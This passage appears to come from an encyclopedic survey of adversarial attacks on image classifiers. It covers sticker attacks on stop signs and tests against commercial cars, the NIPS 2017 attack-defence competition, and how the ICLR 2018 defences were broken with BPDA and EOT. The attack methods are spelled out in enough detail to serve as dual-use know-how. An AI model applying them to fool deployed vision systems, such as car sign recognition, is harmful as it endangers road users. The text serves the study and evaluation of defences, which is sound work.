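Here δ is the change to the sign, and $T_i$ turns and scales it to fit photograph $x_i$. The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere, and $NPS$ is Sharif's penalty for unprintable colours. To choose where the stickers would go, the group first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrated the change in the few areas where the classifier was most sensitive. They then ran it again with stickers only in those areas, shaped to resemble graffiti.

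In the laboratory tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car that approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier classified the stop sign as the chosen speed limit sign.

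| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The group had trained both research classifiers itself and knew their weights. LISA-CNN was a small network that recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs added.

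The group also cropped every image by hand before classifying it, so the sign filled the picture the network received. With less exact, partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They still caused some misclassification 90% of the time on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

### From classifying a sign to finding it

A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's pictures and videos. Both detected every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones.

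Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector might be harder to fool than a classifier. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it for a classifier removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the adversarial pattern shifts position within the box from one frame to the next. The sticker group's classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas YOLO used at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction and could use the sign's surroundings.

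These were good reasons to doubt that results on a classifier would apply to a car. But the stickers had been designed to fool the two classifiers, so the test did not measure how well a detector would resist an attack designed for it. Lu's group claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

That changed by December. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built physical objects that fooled a detector, and digital examples that fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the changes had to be large. The sticker group also adapted its attack to YOLO. It reported on Robohub, a robotics website, that YOLO missed a real stop sign with the new stickers in almost every frame of a video, and that the same stickers could fool Faster R-CNN.

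### Tests on commercial cars

Manufacturers do not publish the networks in their cars, so an attacker usually has to develop an attack on a public model and rely on it transferring to the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions.

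Attacks mostly failed in a broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular car models of 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the stop-sign stickers, and computed each on two public detectors. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and they drove past each altered sign three times. Only two combinations worked, both on one car's stop-sign function, and they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

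Wang's group found a likely reason in the cars' memory. Three of the four models stored a sign after detecting it for one second and kept it for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's location. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. With ten such moments and an independent 90% chance of success at each, the attack works only 35% of the time. Making the car detect a false sign takes only one success, so even a 10% chance at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance overall. Lu's group had assumed in 2017 that a car would need to recognise the sign in most frames, but with this kind of memory one brief detection can be enough.

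When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model's weights. They ran their road tests only on sunny afternoons, on a car-park roof, at 5 miles per hour.

False signs have worked better, as expected from this analysis. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a text-to-image model to design signs that made cars display a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. The researchers tested two commercial systems, driving past the sign ten times in each scenario, and report an overall success rate of 97%. Like Wang's group, they judged success by what the car displayed and did not measure whether it would brake or fail to stop.

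Researchers have since attacked other parts of vehicles' vision systems. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black and white stripes that can make a vision system misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

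## The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks they tested it against. Google Brain instead held a competition for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence. On average, the best defence classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly. But the attackers had not seen the final defences, and within months other researchers had reduced the winning method's accuracy to zero in white-box tests.

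### Rules and scoring

The competition opened in July 2017 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and closed on 1 October after three optional development rounds. Teams submitted programs to three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences.

The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, according to their account, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams received 1,000 images for development, and the final round used 5,000 secret ones. The organisers deliberately chose images that were easy to classify. In the first development round, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 of Tramèr and colleagues correctly classified 97.9% of the unaltered images, compared with 79.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

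For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 (0.016 to 0.063) and gave the value to the attack. Every program had 500 seconds per batch. The organisers clipped any change larger than ε and then passed the altered images to every defence. Attacks could not query the defences.

A defence $d$ earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly. With $A$ as the set of attacks, $N$ as the number of images and $y_k$ as the correct label of image $I_k$, its score was

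$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big]$$

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. An attack's score was likewise the share of points it won over all defences and images.

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ignored opponents that crashed or ran out of time, and judging by the published totals, 145 attacks and 105 defences counted. Each defence's score therefore covered 725,000 altered images.

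### The momentum attack

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's attack, which tackled a problem that Kurakin's group had found on ImageNet. The group had found that many-step attacks are stronger than FGSM on the network used to compute them, but transfer less well to other networks.

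Dong's group compared computing an adversarial image to training a network. FGSM "underfits" because its straight-line approximation is poor for large changes. A many-step attack "overfits" because it follows one network's gradient into a small region that other networks may classify correctly. Momentum, a standard technique in network training, makes the attack follow a running total of gradients instead of only the latest one:

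$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at $g_0 = 0$. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. At each step the attack multiplies the old total by a constant μ, and its adversarial images transferred best with μ = 1, which keeps all of the old total. With $T$ steps of size α = ε/$T$, the perturbation cannot exceed the L∞ budget.

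Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is +3, then −1, then +2. The ordinary iterative attack moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the momentum attack moves it up three times.

The table shows how often images computed on an ordinary Inception v3 fooled each network, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the two iterative attacks.

| Network attacked | FGSM | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
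|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled the iterative attack's success on both ordinary networks that were not used to create the adversarial images. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made the attack's successive steps point in more similar directions, which they thought helped it escape regions peculiar to one network. They also offered the simpler explanation that similar steps cancel less, so the total L2 change is larger, as in the one-pixel example, and larger changes may transfer better.

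To improve transfer further, the team attacked several networks at once, as Liu's group had done, but averaged the networks' logits instead of their probabilities. Images that Dong's group computed on three ordinary networks fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time with averaged logits and 83.3% with averaged probabilities. Ensemble-trained networks were harder to fool. Images computed on six other networks fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 23.3% of the time with momentum and 9.9% without it.

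The winning untargeted entry took ten steps against eight public networks, four of them adversarially trained. One of the eight was the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, on which many competitors had built their defences. In the targeted track, the team found that chosen labels did not transfer between networks, so it attacked public networks that defenders were likely to be using.

### The feature-guided denoiser

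TSAIL's defence passes each image through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) used a U-net as the denoiser. A U-net processes the image at progressively coarser scales and then returns to full size, with extra connections that preserve fine detail. The U-net estimates the adversarial change, and the defence subtracts it from the image.

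Liao's group first trained the denoiser to make the pixels match the original image. At ε = 16/255, this reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but Inception v3's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining differences grew through the classifier's layers, and by the top layer they were almost as large as without the denoiser.

The group therefore trained the denoiser to preserve what the classifier computes from the image. If $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the denoised one and $f_l$ the output of the classifier's layer $l$, the new loss is

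$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the training needs no labels. With $l$ set to the last convolutional layer, accuracy on the same adversarial images rose to 67.4%. On adversarial images computed on Inception v4, which was not used in training, accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 41.0% for the undefended classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.1%.

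The name "denoiser" is slightly misleading. Liao and colleagues examined a version trained to preserve the logits and found that its output differed more from the original pixels than the adversarial image did. They concluded that it removed some of the attacker's change but also added changes that helped the classifier.

For the competition, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks and averaged their logits. Two of the networks were ensemble-trained.

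### Small changes to public networks

The second-placed defence, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), needed no training. It enlarged each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels. An image $r$ pixels across fits in $(332 - r)^2$ positions, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

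They expected random resizing and padding to disrupt many-step attacks most, because such attacks fit their changes closely to one network. On images that the networks had originally classified correctly, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to zero, and the defence restored it to 96.9%. Against FGSM with ε = 10/255, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. The attacker did not know about the defence in either case. Later attacks that accounted for the randomness defeated the defence.

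The competition entry applied the method to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, averaging its predictions over 30 random patterns. This raised the network's score from 77.3% to 92.4%.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov's fourth-placed defence, entered as "erko", was simpler still. It smoothed each image with a median filter over two-by-two squares and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. In Berdibekov's tests at ε = 16/255, adversarial images crafted against four such networks fooled their average every time without the filter, but only 39% of the time with it. Against images crafted on ordinary networks, the filter raised the error rate from 29% to 35%. The filter therefore helped mainly by making the defended networks differ from the public versions that attackers had used.

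### The final scores

The table shows the leading defences, the organisers' strongest baseline and the defence with the best worst-case score. A defence's worst-case score is its accuracy against the most damaging attack submitted. The organisers calculated this score after the competition, and it did not affect the ranking.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL, feature-guided denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
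| 2 | iyswim, random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko, median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes, random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline, ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline. Its targeted attack produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a 20-step iterative baseline.

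Sangxia Huang came second in both attack tracks. Huang's untargeted attack scored 77.7% and was the most consistent, fooling even the most resistant defence on 34.1% of images. Like EOT, it averaged gradients over random transformations of the image. Huang left the transformations out of the targeted attack because they sharply reduced its success, even on networks whose weights were known.

The team iwiwi placed fourth among untargeted attacks with a network trained to produce the changes to an image directly. The attack scored 76.9% and took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 seconds for TSAIL's attack. Its changes resembled jigsaw pieces, and classifiers often labelled the altered images "jigsaw puzzle".

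The best attack and the best defence could both score highly because both averages included weak opponents. The FGSM baseline ranked 44th, so about half of the untargeted attacks did worse than a method from 2014. The defence scores also included targeted attacks, which made up 65 of the 156 submitted and were generally much weaker. A real attacker can choose the strongest method, so the worst-case column is a better guide to security. By that measure, Moraes would have beaten TSAIL easily, but even Moraes's defence failed on 46% of images against one attack.

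The baseline's history suggests that secrecy helped the defenders. Tramèr's group reports that its network came first among 70 defences in the first development round, also with 95.3%, and that the group then released the weights. In the final round, the same network scored 77.3%, and only 1.9% against one attack. Better attacks and different test images may explain part of the drop, but competitors could now compute adversarial images directly on the network. Most of the final defences were built on it, and Moraes's entry was the same network with random changes to the image before classification.

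### White-box tests of the winning defence

Liao and colleagues also reported strong results against attacks they called white-box. But they computed the adversarial images on the classifier without its denoiser, so the attacker was unaware of the defence, as they acknowledged in a footnote.

In February 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the missing test in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using PGD to attack the denoiser and classifier together as one network. They could do this because the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients. At ε = 2/255 (0.008), accuracy was 75% on adversarial images computed against the classifier alone and 0% on those computed against both.

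In April, Athalye and Carlini (2018) confirmed the result in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the code and weights that Liao's group had released. Unmodified PGD with ε = 4/255 (0.016) reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

Uesato's group tested the main idea of each defence separately, without the adversarial training that competitors had often added. The competition entry, which averaged four networks, might therefore have been somewhat harder to break than the version they tested. But ensemble adversarial training would probably have added little, because Kannan's group found almost no white-box robustness in an Inception v3 trained that way.

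Liao and colleagues had argued that defences against black-box attacks matter more than defences against white-box attacks, because attackers are less likely to have the weights of a system in use. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know which kind of defence is in place, and that any serious attacker would consider the possibility. Such an attacker could train a similar denoiser and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MagNet's autoencoders. The competition did not test this kind of attack, because attackers had to prepare for more than a hundred unknown defences at once.

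The leading defences resisted general transfer attacks for longer. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) tested adversarial images computed on Inception v3 under an L2 budget. The momentum attack fooled the denoiser on 7.8% of images, and the paper's improved version did so on 14.0%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) reports an average success rate of 47.9% for its attack against seven defences, including the competition's top three, compared with 29.8% for the best earlier attack it tested.

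Two contests in 2018 were harder for defenders. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) let attacks query each model up to 1,000 times per image. The other contest, a successor to the Google Brain competition, gave a defence credit for an image only if it withstood every attack. The winning defence, described in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), had 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. The network combined adversarial training with denoising of its internal features, and it had 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box PGD attack with 2,000 steps.

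## Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018

In the Google Brain competition, attackers never saw the final defences. Several groups made the stronger claim in 2017 that their defences would withstand attackers who knew both the weights and the method. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted nine such defences for its 2018 meeting. Within weeks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had tested all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The claims held for the other two, which used adversarial training.

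### The papers and the rules of the test

In a conference talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at ICLR that year. They tested the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. In their paper, they name three that they left out. Aditi Raghunathan's and Aman Sinha's groups had proved guarantees for their defences, and Tramèr's group claimed only black-box robustness for ensemble adversarial training.

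Athalye's group attacked each defence under the distance measure and budget that its designers had chosen. The attacker knew the weights and the defence, but not the random numbers the defence would draw for a given image. Any wrong label counted as a success on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label. The group also reproduced the original results with the original attacks, so faulty copies of the defences are unlikely to explain its findings.

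Athalye and colleagues estimated that evaluation took up about half of most of the nine papers, and iterative attacks were routine by then. But seven of the defences had a feature that made those attacks fail.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye's group named this feature obfuscated gradients. It is a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. In the one-step-trained ImageNet networks, by contrast, the masking had developed during training. The group found three kinds:

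- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices. A gradient computed for one choice may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a long loop, such as one that cleans the image a little at a time. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than a billionth of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows about 190 million times.

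The table compares accuracy under the strongest attack in each original paper with accuracy under the attacks of Athalye's group.

| Defence | Obfuscated gradient | Dataset and budget | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 (8/255) | 50%, or 80% with adversarial training | 0%, or 30% with adversarial training |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 averaging 0.005 (1.3/255) per colour value | Over 60% | 0% |
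| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 (8/255) | No accuracy claimed | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 (about 4/255) | 51% | 9%, or 0% at 8/255 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 (8/255) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 (8/255) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 of about 4 | 70% to over 95%, with no limit on the change | 55% |
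| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 (8/255) | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 (about 4/255) | 16% | 15% |

### Replacing the missing slope

Many defences clean an image with a function $g$ and then pass it to an ordinary classifier $f$. If $g$ has no useful gradient, the attacker cannot trace the classifier's gradient back to the original pixels. But $g$ has to leave ordinary images recognisable, so its output is close to its input, and the slope of the input with respect to itself is 1. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses this slope in place of the real one:

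$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$ exactly as the defence would, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to $\hat{x}$.

Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixel values of 0.33 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Under BPDA, the attacker still rounds the pixel to 0.3 on the forward pass and finds that the classifier's loss has a slope of +2 there. On the backward pass, the attacker treats rounding as the identity, uses +2 as the slope at 0.33 too, and raises the pixel in small steps. The loss is unchanged at 0.34, but at 0.36, which is still within a budget of 8/255, the pixel rounds to 0.4 and the loss jumps by about 0.2.

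If a step does not resemble the identity, the attacker can replace it with any smooth function that approximates the step, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the step on both passes, which means attacking a slightly different network from the defender's. This was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack.

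For stochastic gradients, the group used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, which averages gradients over many random choices.

Reparameterisation deals with long loops. If $g$ is the loop, the attacker looks for a function $h$ that produces only images the loop would leave unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The attacker then sets $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$ instead of the pixels. The loop leaves every candidate unchanged, so $f(g(h(z)))$ equals $f(h(z))$, and the attacker can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

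### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) started from Goodfellow's theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. To break the linearity, they replaced each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6).

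Ordinary PGD cannot make small changes to a row of 0s and 1s, so Buckman's group designed a version for such inputs. This attack left the encoded CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy. Adversarial training with seven steps of the same attack raised accuracy to about 80%, compared with 46% for the MIT group's network at the same budget.

In the paper's own tests, adversarial images computed on another adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. This was a sign of trouble, because an attack that used the encoded network's own weights had reduced accuracy less.

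Athalye's group applied BPDA. On the backward pass, they replaced the jump at each threshold $k/l$, where $l$ is the number of levels, with a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel at 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1, so the attacker can add the network's slopes for those six inputs to find which way to move the pixel. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, so the encoding by itself added no measurable robustness.

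The adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under the attack Buckman's group had used but 30% under BPDA, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and learned to resist only that attack, much like the ImageNet networks that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step attacks.

### Random choices

Random resizing and padding, the second-placed defence in the NIPS competition, can transform an image using any of 12,528 patterns. Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern at once, but they called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that the attack would converge. They tested three weaker attackers. One did not know about the defence, another prepared the image for a single fixed pattern, and the most effective used a small fixed set of patterns. That attack reduced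 Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had classified correctly.

EOT does not need to try every pattern, because a few new ones at each step give a good enough estimate of the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack was weak because it fitted its changes too closely to a small, fixed set of patterns. They counted their own attack as successful only if the network misclassified an image ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0%, and the network always gave the label the attacker had chosen.

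Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in every layer, with odds that depend on the size of each neuron's output. Guneet Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single gradient step, computed for one random selection of neurons. Athalye's group added up ten gradients at every step, each for a new selection, and fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. At the larger budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0%. It stayed below 10% even when the group counted every image the defence classified correctly at least once in ten tries.

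### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences tried to turn an altered image back into a typical one before classifying it. PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a network to estimate how probable an image is, then searches within the perturbation budget for the most probable version. Song's group dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attacks would take too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping the search on the backward pass, and it cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

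Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, was the hardest of the seven to break. It uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image of a digit. To classify an image $x$, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the $z$ whose digit is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. If the generator could produce only ordinary digits, an adversarial change could not reach the classifier.

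Samangouei's group attacked the defence by tracing the gradient back through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the image, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attacker with no limit can always replace the image entirely, so these low figures showed that the attack was missing changes that would have fooled the classifier.

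Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the generator itself can produce adversarial examples. They used reparameterisation, with $G$ in the role of $h$:

$$\min_{z} \; \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c\, \ell(G(z))$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. After 50,000 gradient steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded on every image. The average L2 change was about 2.1, 46% larger than the 1.45 for an undefended network. A perfect Defense-GAN, which always found the closest digit the generator could make, would leave these images unchanged and misclassify them all.

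The real defence's search, however, stops at a digit that is only roughly the closest, and this small error was enough to make the attack fail. The group therefore ran BPDA on the defence as built and succeeded on 45% of images. The successful changes measured up to about 4 in L2 distance, more than the distance between some pairs of different digits. The remaining 55% accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, because it depends on errors in the defender's search that attackers might be able to predict with a better method. In the talk, Athalye and colleagues offered Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge to other attackers.

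### Objections from the designers

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers, and two groups responded with reservations about what the tests had covered.

Chuan Guo's group proposed five ways to transform an image before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling in the gaps, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. They credited much of the protection to random choices that the attacker could not know. Athalye's group defeated cropping with EOT, colour reduction and compression with BPDA, and pixel deletion and quilting with both. Guo and colleagues replied that quilting might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the defender did it, which may be true but is a weaker claim than robustness to white-box attacks.

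Xingjun Ma and colleagues objected that they had never proposed a defence. Their paper presented local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a way to study adversarial examples. LID compares the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, measured in one of the network's layers:

$$\text{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

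Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and about 19 for three at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. Adversarial images tended to have higher LID, and Ma's group trained a detector on this difference. They also tested the detector against an attack that penalised high LID, and the attack never succeeded.

Athalye and colleagues accepted that the method was not meant as a defence, but tested it because others might use it as one. They traced the attack's failure to its gradient, which pulls the image towards its current neighbours even though those neighbours change as the image moves. They didn't need to repair the attack, because high-confidence adversarial images worked without taking the detector into account. These images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98%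 of unaltered images.

A more general objection is that Athalye's group broke some defences one part at a time and seldom tested them together with adversarial training. The group conceded both points but replied that combining weak defences rarely produces a strong one, as Warren He and colleagues had found with detectors, and that some combinations, such as thermometer encoding with adversarial training, do worse than adversarial training alone. How well the untested combinations would work remained an open question.

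### The two defences that held

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network below what Mądry's group at MIT had claimed. They noted that Mądry's group had already run every test they recommended for masked gradients. The claim covered only L∞ changes to small images.

Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, resembles PGD training but takes less computation. The defender trains one network, computes many-step adversarial images on it, and adds them to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on one-step attacks. The second network also learns to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial copy. Na's group had tested the defence properly with the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015. This claim held mainly because it was modest, since PGD training gives over 70% accuracy at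 the same budget.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks work better than many-step attacks. The many-step attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
2. Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, as with thermometer encoding.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images, as with Defense-GAN.
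4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The group suggested trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but designers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network at a strength the network learns during adversarial training. According to the paper that introduced it, the method shows none of the five signs.

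Popovic's group compared adversarially trained networks with and without noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using a budget of 4/255 (0.016). Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The apparent gain had come from obfuscated gradients. The group recommended adding EOT to the checklist, but warned that even this might miss some cases.

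### The same failures after 2018

Attackers continued to break new defences in much the same way. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), in which Tramèr's group broke thirteen defences, argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful tuning to the defence. By 2025, later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as a "persistent cycle".

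Even adversarial training can mask gradients. *Auto-ART* cites a finding that TRADES, a popular variant that balances accuracy on clean and adversarial images, masks them under some settings. It also describes a related fault where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and points the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed to correct for this outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

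In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". It gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several inner layers. It then adjusts every layer's scores to a common scale and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two fooled layers cannot decide the result. Attacks that could change the image without limit produced pictures that looked like the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

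In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence from the published code and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack and PGD were separate attacks, and each row below PGD adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
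| Computing the images on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a loss on the logits | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Every technique was already known, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that applying known techniques thoroughly was now enough to break a defence.

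Fort, the defence's co-author, found a bug in the first version of the attack that let it make changes ten times as large as the budget allowed. The figures above come from the corrected attack, which still broke the defence. Zhang's group now recommends saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

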